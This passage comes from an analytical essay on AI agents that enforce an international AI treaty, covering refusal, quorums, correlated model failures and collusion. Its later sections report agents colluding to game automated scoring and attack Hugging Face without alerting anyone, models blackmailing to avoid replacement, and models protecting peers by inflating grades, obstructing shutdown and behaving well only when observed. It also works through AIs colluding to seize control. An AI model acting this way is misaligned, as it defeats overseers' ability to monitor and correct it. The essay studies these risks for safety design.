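Covering every agent still leaves a gap if no agent sees the whole job. A could tell one agent to clean data, another to test code and others to arrange electricity and repair faulty chips. Each might conclude that its own task is lawful, or that any violation is some other agent's doing. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this danger for teams of agents but offer no firm solution. One possible solution is to reserve for a treaty-following agent some task that requires knowing the size of the run. The treaty could require such an agent to schedule the chips, for example, because the scheduler has to know how many the run will use and for how long. A would then have to evade that requirement,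 perhaps by using ordinary software that doesn't check whether the run is allowed.

An agent might also argue that the ceiling binds A but not the agent itself, because an AI agent is neither a state nor a party to the treaty, just as a private citizen has no direct duties under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. To address this, Maas and Olasunkanmi recommend that the treaty expressly name the agents or model families it covers. They also want states to accept that their agents' conduct counts legally as their own.

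### The ceiling and the fund

Suppose the treaty covers all of A's capable agents and they follow it. A's leaders order the forbidden run, and the agents refuse. The leaders can still turn to human engineers. But if agents normally do nine tenths of the work and the same engineers have to do all of it, a six-month project takes five years. That gives the other parties much longer to notice, and A may decide that the run is no longer worth the trouble.

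This protection depends on how much A relies on its agents. If they do only half the work, their refusal stretches a six-month project to one year. Distributed refusal is therefore weakest early on, when many people still know how to train a large system, and grows stronger if those skills fade. A party that plans to cheat would have a reason to keep human engineers in practice.

Contributions to the fund are harder to enforce this way, because the agents have nothing to refuse if A's leaders never order the payment. They might refuse a related order. For example, if the leaders ask for a national budget that leaves out the contribution, an agent could decline to draft it because the plan itself would breach the treaty. This could greatly inconvenience A's government, but the fund would still receive nothing.

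Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that AI-guiding treaties can "constrain—or compel" the actions of agents, and they hope that states could make nearly irrevocable commitments to share the benefits of AI. But their definition of a treaty-following agent mentions only refusal, and the check described above starts when an agent receives a goal or plans an action. To compel a payment, the parties would need something else to start the process, such as a due date. The agent would also need access to A's accounts and authority to pay without A's approval. Refusal works because A needs its agents' help, but A could block a payment by withholding the passwords the agent needs.

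The reply is stronger if A grants the access when it signs, because it then wants the ceiling and is willing to pay for it. A could set up an automatic transfer of the fund's share from every sale of AI services. If its leaders later changed their minds, they would have to cancel the transfer, and their agents would refuse to help. In the earlier example, North needed a similar way to bind itself in the first year. Refusal can therefore make an existing payment harder to stop, although it cannot start one.

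The parties could also turn the duty into a prohibition, so that no agent may pay out AI income until someone has deducted the fund's share. A's leaders presumably want to spend that income, and if they need agents to move it, they have to pay the fund first. Both methods fail if A can move its money through people or ordinary banking software, or if it disguises AI income as something else, such as savings from using AI in its own factories.

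The other parties do not need the agents' help to discover that A has stopped paying altogether. As *Treaty-Following AI* points out, the recipients of a regular transfer would presumably notice soon if it failed to arrive, while a violation inside a state's own networks could stay hidden for much longer. A forbidden training run is a violation of the second kind. Distributed refusal therefore helps most with the ban on such runs, which the other parties would find harder to police themselves than the payments.

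Compelling an AI to carry out a treaty raises a moral problem that only requiring it to refuse violations mostly avoids. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3* objected that an AI bound to obey the law in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. A treaty that only requires refusal could not make an AI do this, though it could still lead the AI to refuse to help someone it ought to help. If treaties could compel AIs to act, two governments could agree to return each other's dissidents, and their AIs would carry out the agreement. The parties might reasonably allow compulsion for payments and little else.

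### Should a refusing agent tell anyone?

If A's agents refuse to work on the forbidden run but tell no one else, B never learns that A tried. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes no general duty to report. Its closest suggestions are treaty provisions that trigger a notification when a threshold is passed, and agents that would police private agents.

The rules that companies now give their models also discourage them from reporting misconduct. Anthropic's constitution accepts that reporting serious human misconduct to outsiders could be justified in principle, but asks Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation for now, because it says Claude's judgement is not yet good enough. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise tells models not to take it upon themselves to enforce the law by whistleblowing. A treaty could authorise such reports, and would need to if the parties want them.

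A would be reluctant to agree that its agent must report to B, because the agent would then be a foreign informant with access to A's military plans. A might accept a narrower duty, in which the agent records only that it refused an order under the ceiling clause and a neutral inspector can read the record. The contract between X and Y already includes a neutral inspector of this kind.

Even these records would contain many false alarms. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine each agent making tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. If A runs 10,000 agents that each make 100,000 decisions a year, they make a billion decisions in total. If one in a million is a mistaken refusal, the inspector would receive about 1,000 false alarms a year, nearly three a day. A real attempt would be easy to miss among them, and A could add to the confusion by giving its agents borderline orders.

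### How well do current systems keep to written rules?

AI systems already handle legal texts fairly well. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a student contest in international law. Judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity. In another experiment, the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law but had not used it to reach their answers. So an agent's written reasoning may not show why it allowed an action.

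An agent can understand a rule and still break it when its principal wants something else. The closest test of this is LARA, which the Aithos Foundation launched in May 2026 and extended in *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*. LARA puts a model in a simulated business, where it can send emails, manage customer records and make phone calls. Each of the ten original scenarios includes an instruction that would often be harmless but in that setting requires the model to break the EU's AI Act or data protection law. In one, a telecom agent handling a routine change of plan has instructions to collect details of the customer's lifestyle for advertisers. A panel of AI judges reads the transcript and passes the model if it refused the illegal act.

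Without any instruction to follow the law, models complied in 31 per cent of runs on average. The researchers then told each model which jurisdiction it was in and instructed it to follow EU law and its provider's usage policy. They also gave it the relevant statutes and worked examples of violations, including the patterns in the test. Average compliance rose to 44 per cent. The best model reached about 70 per cent, and no open-weight model (one whose internal settings anyone can download) exceeded 39 per cent.

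One reader objected that the study's title was misleading because the models did not break the law on their own initiative. The deployer had told them to obey the law but also ordered the illegal act. The criticism of the title is fair, but these conflicting orders make the study more relevant to treaties, where the danger is that a government adopts a rule and later orders its agents to break it. Another reader compared the scenarios to a company whose legal and marketing departments say different things.

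The study tested only instructions, however, and the parties to a treaty could also train their agents to follow it. They could add separate systems to screen each action, which the study left out. Its second part suggests that developers' choices make a large difference. The share of runs in which a model broke its own maker's usage policy ranged from 2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.3. Nine of the 16 models did so in most runs. These figures are less reliable than the legal ones, since no lawyer checked the AI judges' verdicts and the policies differ between companies. Still, the Aithos Foundation notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke their makers' policies least often, are the only two providers with documents that commit the model itself to certain behaviour. Most of the other policies only restrict what customers may do.

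An agent can also fail by doing more than anyone asked. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which, when facing replacement or a change in their assigned goal, leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often despite direct commands not to. The models in LARA were too obedient to the person giving the orders, but a model that disobeys orders could break a treaty that its government intended to keep.

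To see how such rates would affect the ceiling, suppose the forbidden run involves 20 separate jobs, and agents refuse each one 44 per cent of the time. The chance that A gets through all 20 without a refusal is about one in 110,000, but A can repeat each order until an agent accepts. If the attempts are independent, A needs about 36 in total on average. Even if agents refuse 98 per cent of the time, A needs an average of 1,000 attempts, which it could make in an afternoon.

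A human engineer who has refused once will remember the request and may tell a colleague. A fresh copy of an agent has no memory of earlier refusals unless someone has given it a record of them, so a determined government could repeat an order until a copy complies. Average compliance rates are therefore a poor guide to how well distributed refusal would work against such a government. Retrying would get past an agent that refuses 98 per cent of forbidden orders at random with little delay to the run, while an agent that refuses only half of them could stop the run if it refuses the same ones every time and one of those is essential.

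## Are many systems safer than one if any of them can fail?

The ceiling on training depends on one AI system under a joint guarantor and on five under distributed refusal. Engineers often prefer several safeguards to one because the rest keep working when one breaks, but this only helps if a violator has to get past more than one of them. Under distributed refusal, A needs only its own agents for a forbidden run, so the other four parties' systems do nothing to stop it even if they work perfectly.

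### Missed violations and wrongful enforcement

An enforcer can miss a violation, or it can block or punish something that the agreement allows. It can only miss a violation if somebody cheats, but it can wrongly punish parties that keep their word. If the five parties start 1,000 lawful training runs a year and attempt two forbidden ones, a guarantor that gets 5 per cent of each kind wrong will block about 50 lawful runs a year and miss a forbidden one about once in ten years. But that missed run could do more harm than all the blocked ones together, so the parties also have to consider how bad each error would be.

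A guarantor that wrongly withholds an authorisation delays a party. If it wrongly disables a data centre, it might start the war the parties hoped to avoid. If it stops detecting violations, all five parties lose its protection at once, and they may have let their own monitoring lapse because they relied on the guarantor.

The worst case is a guarantor that turns its powers against the parties. If they have given it more than half of their capacity, they probably can't defeat it, and it is then more dangerous than the cheating it was supposed to prevent. Under distributed refusal, a failure of A's system leaves A free to cheat but gives nobody new powers over B. This difference comes mostly from what the guarantor is allowed to do. A single shared system that can only withhold authorisations could halt large training runs everywhere but could not seize anything.

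### A model with five systems

A determined party can repeat an order until a copy of its AI complies, so a system protects the ceiling only if it has no weakness that such a party could find. Suppose each system, joint or national, has a 5 per cent chance of having such a weakness. This figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. All of one party's agents count as a single system because copies of a model share its weaknesses.

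A joint guarantor then leaves a 5 per cent chance that the ceiling is unprotected. With distributed refusal, each party's system has a 95 per cent chance of being sound. If weaknesses are independent, the chance that all five systems are sound is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 per cent, which leaves a 22.6 per cent chance that at least one party could cheat. To match the guarantor, each national system would need to have about a 1 per cent chance of a weakness, a fifth of the guarantor's.

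On average, though, the two arrangements leave the same number of parties unguarded. Five systems with a 5 per cent chance of failure each give an average of 0.25 unguarded parties, and so does a 5 per cent chance of all five being unguarded at once. The guarantor fails less often, but its failure leaves every party unguarded. Which arrangement is better therefore depends on how the harm grows with the number of parties free to cheat. If one unguarded party does as much harm as five, the guarantor is clearly better, because the chance of having at least one is 5 per cent with the guarantor and 22.6 per cent with separate systems. If the harm grows with the square of the number, from 1 for one unguarded party to 25 for five, the expected harm is 1.25 with the guarantor and 0.30 with distributed refusal.

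Which of these is closer to the truth depends on why the parties wanted a ceiling. If they wanted to preserve the balance of power, a single secret violator may be worse than five, because it gains an advantage over the parties that comply. Five violators are worse than one if the parties think that very large systems are dangerous in themselves. It also matters who the violator is, since in more than half of the 22.6 per cent the only unguarded party is C, D or E, each of which has just a tenth of the world's capacity.

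The parties could make cheating much harder by requiring several approvals. For example, they could use chips that start a large run only after three parties' systems have approved it. A forbidden run would then require at least three of the five systems to fail. The chance that three particular systems fail and the other two do not is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.0113 per cent. There are ten ways to choose three systems from five, so the chance that exactly three fail is about 0.113 per cent. Adding the small chance that four or five fail brings the total to 0.12 per cent, or about one in 860.

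This assumes that a weakness in A's system makes a weakness in B's no more likely. A *common-cause failure* is one underlying fault that makes several systems fail together. Suppose that one fifth of each system's failure probability comes from a fault that hits all five. Then there is a 1 per cent chance that this fault makes every system fail. In the other 99 per cent of cases, each system has about a 4 per cent chance of its own weakness, and there is a 0.06 per cent chance that at least three have one. The total is about 1.1 per cent, nine times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared fault.

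| Chance of failure | Independent | One fifth shared | Entirely shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guarantor | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| At least one of five systems | 22.6% | 19.4% | 5% |
| At least three of five systems | 0.12% | 1.1% | 5% |

Shared faults make the rows more alike. If all five parties used copies of the same model, they would either all be protected or all be exposed, much as with a joint guarantor. Adding systems does little to reduce the risk from shared faults. With nine systems and five required approvals, the chance of failure falls to 0.003 per cent if weaknesses are independent, but stays at 1 per cent if one fifth of each system's failure probability comes from faults they all share.

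The model gives every system the same chance of failure, although the parties might test one guarantor more thoroughly than five national systems, and A might seek approval from the three weakest systems. It ignores repairs and human engineers. It also treats failures as accidents, which excludes deliberate cooperation among the systems and sabotage by a party.

### The cost of asking everyone

If three approvals are good, five may look better. But each system can also refuse a lawful run by mistake. Suppose each one wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them, independently of the others. If every system has to consent, a lawful run goes ahead only when all five approve, so 22.6 per cent of lawful runs are blocked. The same calculation as before gives the results for other thresholds:

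| Approvals needed | Forbidden run can get through | Lawful run wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A party with a lawful project can explain itself and ask again, but so can a party with an unlawful one.

Requiring unanimity looks even worse if the systems share faults. If one fifth of each kind of error is shared, requiring all five approvals instead of three lowers the chance of missing a violation only from 1.06 to 1.00 per cent, while wrongly blocked runs rise from 1.1 to 19.4 per cent. The parties would often frustrate each other for almost no added protection. The right number of approvals therefore depends on how independent the systems are.

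### Programs that fail together

Engineers first relied on duplicates for hardware, where parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning doesn't apply directly to software, whose faults are design mistakes. Hardware duplicates can also fail together. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

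Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

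Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight versions failed together. Separating the teams did not prevent this, since every shared fault Knight and Leveson examined affected versions from both universities. In one of them, programmers checking whether three points lie on a straight line forgot that the point they were measuring from could lie between the other two.

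Knight and Leveson concluded only that several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. They also warned that their result might not extend beyond this one small program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to AI coding agents from several companies and found that the result extended to AI programmers, at least on the same task. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115. Many of the programs had used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

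Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for three programs that decided by majority. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures, and two sound partners can easily outvote it. Voting helped much less with mistakes that several programs shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 times. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 other programming problems. On these, three or five versions achieved a little over 40 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written them all.

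The parties could not establish by testing that their systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption where the required reliability is extremely high. If the five systems did fail independently, the chance of all five failing together would be one in 3.2 million. Confirming that figure would take millions of realistic attempts to cheat.

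### Do AI models share their mistakes?

The systems in an agreement would have to judge orders and read a treaty, which is more like answering questions than writing a missile program. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models on another 14,042. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Pairs among the 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among the 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

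Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes grew more alike as ability rose. It studied 130 models, comparing each with others of similar ability from different developers, and used a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. When models graded other models' answers, they were more generous to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. So if the parties use one AI to inspect another, they should probably choose an inspector that is dissimilar to the AI it inspects.

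Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two AI responses. These three models, from three companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. They nevertheless made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. (Zero would mean no linear relationship between their errors, and one would mean errors on exactly the same items.)

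If *n* systems have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. This standard formula gives 1.4 for these three models. Estimates for other tasks are similarly low. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

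In the earlier model, where one fifth of each system's failure probability is shared, the correlation between two systems' failures is about 0.19. To reach this correlation of 0.56, nearly three fifths must be shared. The chance that at least three of five systems fail is then about 2.9 per cent, so requiring three approvals would be less than twice as safe as relying on one system. This is a rough guide at best, because judging chatbot responses is very different from refusing to help with a forbidden run. Refusals might be more robust than these judgements, or the same trick might defeat them in every system.

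The result also assumes that shared faults hit all five systems, which correlations between pairs cannot show. Suppose three systems each fail in half of all cases, and every pair fails together in a quarter of all cases. All three might fail together in a quarter of cases, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all answered 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics questions wrongly, while a detailed statistical model based on pairs predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent was only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The parties should still measure directly how often enough systems fail together to let a violation through, rather than infer it from pairs.

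Legal questions may be especially relevant to a treaty. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

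### Where shared faults come from

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that models from different vendors are not reliably independent. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a misconception common there can reach all of them. They also build on each other's models, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The paper lists both causes and adds that developers test against the same benchmarks, which can leave the same gaps in everyone's testing.

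The parties may not know that their systems are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. B might similarly believe that its system is independent of A's when both descend from a third company's model.

Shared suppliers can cause the same problem outside the models. If all five parties use the same software to check digital signatures, one bug could let a forged waiver of the ceiling past every system. A shared cloud provider poses the same risk, as does a firm that supplies several developers with examples of lawful and unlawful orders.

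The systems also all depend on the same agreement. If its wording leaves A a loophole, such as splitting one large run into stages, five excellent systems may all correctly classify the split run as allowed, and adding a sixth would not help.

The parties could reduce these risks by disclosing what each system was built from and by not counting two systems with the same ancestor as two votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that on some questions about images, models from one family helped to outvote the best model's correct answer. The parties could also include weaker systems, which tend to make different mistakes. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models shared few errors with small open-weight ones, and adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the independent information. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly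 less than the 93.3 per cent that the three models from different companies achieved alone. If C, D and E have less capable systems than A and B, their votes may still be worth having, but including them can make the majority vote somewhat less accurate.

A better option for the ceiling might be to include one component that is not a trained model. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the parts differ. An ordinary program that adds up chip-hours and compares the total with the limit could have bugs, but it would not share a language model's misconceptions, and no excuse could change its result.

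### A guarantor made of several parts

The best reply to the worry about a single point of failure is that a joint guarantor need not be a single model. Each party could train one component, and the guarantor could act only when a *quorum* (a set minimum number of components) agrees. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a similar design for long-lived institutions, in which many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently and take a majority vote. They claim only that this would remove "effectively random" drift in the systems' values. Voting would not remove a flaw that the systems had from the start.

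Using many systems would add little safety unless they were trained separately. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

If its components are reasonably different, a guarantor with a three-of-five quorum has the figures in the bottom row of the first table. Even on the pessimistic estimate, it fails to stop a lone cheater 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for plain distributed refusal. It is also much less likely to punish a party by mistake, because three components would have to make the same mistake.

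But this argument supports quorums, which the parties can use without an empowered guarantor. If A's chips need approvals from three parties' national systems, the protection against missed violations is the same, and no joint body has the power to seize anything. In either design, the components can still fail together if they depend on the same thing. One false reading from a shared electricity meter gives them all wrong data, and a bug in the program that counts their votes can defeat the whole quorum.

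### How many components?

The parties could avoid relying on a single vote counter by having the components exchange messages and agree on a decision themselves. Computer scientists have studied this problem since around 1980. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named it after Byzantine generals who have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. A component with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including sending different messages to different components. The classic result is that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 components to reach agreement if *f* of them may have Byzantine faults, so four components can tolerate one such fault and seven can tolerate two.

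When messages can take any length of time, a group of *n* components cannot wait for every reply, because the *f* faulty ones may never answer. So it has to decide after *n* − *f* replies. But the missing replies might come from sound components that are slow, in which case *f* of the replies that arrived could be false. The other *n* − 2*f* replies, which are sound, have to outnumber the *f* false ones, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

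Suppose the agreement allows one large training run a year, and A and B ask for it at almost the same moment. Two working components hear from A first and approve its run, while two others hear from B first and approve B's. The fifth component is faulty and sends its approval to both A and B. Each run now has three approvals, so both go ahead if the quorum is three of five. With a quorum of four, neither does, and the components have to try again. Five components can therefore tolerate one Byzantine fault if four have to agree. In the earlier model, the chance that two or more of the five fail is 2.3 per cent, even if their failures are independent. With seven components, which can tolerate two faults, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.4 per cent.

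The bound applies only when components have to maintain one shared record, such as who has used this year's allowance or who has paid into the fund, without a trusted referee and with unpredictable delays. If delays have a known limit and messages carry unforgeable signatures, fewer components can be enough. Checking whether a single run exceeds the ceiling is simpler, because the answer for A doesn't depend on what the components told B. A chip that requires three valid signatures out of five can tolerate two faulty components, since those two cannot approve a forbidden run by themselves and the three sound ones can still approve a lawful run.

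The bound also guarantees only that sound components agree with each other. If they all misread the treaty in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. The number of faulty components then exceeds *f*, and the guarantee no longer applies.

A quorum can also fail to reach any decision. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system near Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. The parties could treat the ceiling the same way, because a training run that waits for approval does no harm beyond the delay. The fund has no such safe default, because a deadlock over whether A owes money leaves the money with A.

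## Could the AI systems collude?

Three components of a guarantor might approve a forbidden run because they all make the same mistake, or because they have agreed to approve it. The second case is *collusion*, which means undisclosed cooperation among AI systems against the parties or the agreement. Collusion is worse than a shared mistake because the systems can choose when to fail and can cover for one another afterwards.

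### Who might collude with whom?

In the worst case, all five parties' systems cooperate against all the humans. Together, these systems use all of the world's AI capacity, so no AI would be left outside the conspiracy to resist or report it.

A smaller conspiracy might include only A's and B's systems. If a large run needs three approvals out of five, A's system could approve a forbidden run by B in return for B's approval of one by A, and they would need just one more vote. C, D and E would lose the protection of the ceiling. A's and B's leaders might know nothing about it, since each system could decide by itself that the exchange benefits its own principal. (If the leaders ordered the exchange, two parties would be breaking the agreement and using their AI systems to do it.)

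Instances of a joint guarantor could also collude with each other. The guarantor would have to run many instances at once to check 1,000 training runs a year, read the meters at hundreds of data centres and audit five parties' accounts. The parties would probably use some instances to check the work of others. Suppose one instance finds that another has wrongly cleared one of A's runs. If it hides the mistake because a report might lead the parties to shut down or replace the other instance, the parties have lost their check without knowing it.

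Even with a guarantor, A and B would each still have their own AI workforce, and either workforce could collude with the guarantor.

### The case that designers can prevent it

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that designers can readily avoid collusion, even among systems far more capable than humans. He was writing about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he adapts the argument and asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. The argument therefore doesn't require the systems to have good values.

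To deceive humans together, several AI systems have to recognise each other as willing partners, settle on the same lie, and trust each other to keep to it. This gets harder as the systems differ more in their knowledge, abilities and roles, and as they have fewer ways to communicate. For example, one system might propose a plan while others look for flaws in it. If the proposer can't tell whether its critics would go along with a lie, and would be penalised heavily if exposed, its best strategy is to be honest.

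Suppose the parties ask five systems to estimate separately, from the same electricity records, how much computing A used last month. Honest systems will reach similar figures without communicating, because they are using the same evidence. Dishonest systems have to pick the same false figure, because any system that picks a different one will stand out. The parties lose this advantage if they only ask whether A complied, since a yes-or-no question has just one false answer, so they should ask for figures and reasons as well as votes.

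Collusion is also harder to keep secret when more systems are involved. If each system has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a conspiracy, a conspiracy of five has a 77 per cent chance of staying secret, and a conspiracy of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance. But copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, so if one stays silent, the rest probably will too.

### The case that capable systems would manage it

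The usual objection is that humans should not expect to outwit such systems. If twenty systems much smarter than humans would all do better by cooperating than by exposing each other, they will probably find a way to cooperate, perhaps one that no human has thought of. They may not need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others are likely to reason and cooperate if it expects enough of them to do the same. Humans would struggle to join such a bargain because they cannot predict the systems as well as the systems predict each other. If AIs can also merge by building a joint successor, as Dai suggested, they have an easy way to make the bargain binding.

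Giving the systems different goals may not stop them from colluding. Suppose two systems each value control of the world at 100, continued service to humans at 10 and shutdown at 0. If they were certain they could seize control together and then toss a coin for it, each could expect 50, compared with 10 for continuing to serve. The coin toss would be worth 0 only if their goals were exactly opposed, with each valuing the other's victory at −100. Nobody knows how to give trained systems goals that precise.

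Humans might deter collusion by rewarding a system that exposes the plan. In the same example, if the attempt succeeds with probability *q* and failure means shutdown, it is worth 50*q* to each system, which beats continued service only if *q* is above 20 per cent. If humans offer 40 to any system that exposes the plan, *q* has to be above 80 per cent for joining the attempt to beat reporting it. *q* depends partly on whether the other system accepts the offer. A system that is 90 per cent sure its partner will stay silent, and 85 per cent sure of success if it does, puts *q* at 76.5 per cent and does better by reporting. The reward only works if the systems want something that humans can give them and believe that humans will deliver it.

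Drexler's argument depends on designers controlling what the systems know, remember and say to each other, and being able to reward honest answers. The objection depends on the systems having lasting goals, caring about what happens after their current task, and predicting each other accurately. A system that only estimates A's electricity use may have no such goals. An enforcer seems more likely to have them, because it has to pursue an objective for years and respond to what the parties do. Drexler's argument therefore applies better to individual checks within an agreement than to an armed guarantor. Drexler later wrote that what works will depend greatly on the systems' capabilities.

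### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began to cooperate on a large scale without being asked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a specific weakness. Its designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages on a shared system.

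METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, where they examined about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

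The agents seldom bargained. Most shared their discoveries freely, and some gave up their own chance of passing the test to run a risky experiment for the others. METR saw no sign of free-riding. But in an AI-assisted analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system and only 21 showed a wish to help peers or the collective. A common goal therefore seems to explain more of their cooperation than loyalty does.

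Their cooperation was also often clumsy. Agents ignored agreed pauses, overwrote each other's work and confused each other's identities. But they kept improving how they cooperated, and within five days at least 19 had published keys for signing their messages, so that others could check who had sent them. This gives some support to the claim that capable systems can organise themselves with little effort, at least when they are nearly identical.

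The most worrying finding for an agreement is that no agent raised the alarm. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one decided to take no part. But METR's search found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of no reports would have been about one in 400. So either the agents were less willing to report than that, or their decisions were far from independent. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it.

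These agents were not trying to take power from humans and rarely reasoned about hiding from them. Most of their deceptions targeted automatic checks. Someone told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they accepted assignments from each other. But the parties would presumably train a guarantor's instances to collaborate too.

METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of them. Parties that use AI inspectors to look for collusion would have the same problem.

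### Models that protect other models

A guarantor's instances would also have to report each other's mistakes, even when a report could get another instance shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers in a similar position. Each model had a routine job, such as grading another AI's work or clearing files from a server. If it did the job as instructed, the other AI would be shut down or deleted.

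In the research described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), all eight models protected another AI in some runs, although nobody told them to. Dawn Song, who led the research, explains that they learned about their relationship with the other AI from documents they read during the task. The models inflated grades, interfered with the shutdown, copied the other AI to a different server, or behaved properly only when they believed someone was watching. The highest rate was 99 per cent. Models gave more protection to AIs that had cooperated well with them in the past, but they also gave some to uncooperative ones.

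*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash's differed by more than 20. The effect also had no simple relation to ability. In one model family, larger models generally protected their peers less. More reasoning increased protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2.

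The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models in this test protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the original researchers as suggesting that the behaviour might come from a general aversion to harming other agents or from something like solidarity among AIs. The result with human employees favours the first explanation.

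This makes the experiments weaker evidence of a conspiracy against humans, but an AI that won't give a failing colleague a bad grade is a poor inspector whatever its motive. The danger is probably greater inside a guarantor than between rival national systems. Components that exchange messages every day would build up a record of good cooperation, which increased protection in the experiments. A's and B's national systems may have little contact and a hostile record.

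Training might change the form of the behaviour without removing it. In one small model, the combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct stayed between 15 and 18 per cent through three stages of training. Copying other models became rarer, but behaving well only when observed became more common. Parties that tested only for copying would have concluded that training was solving the problem.

### From copies to rivals

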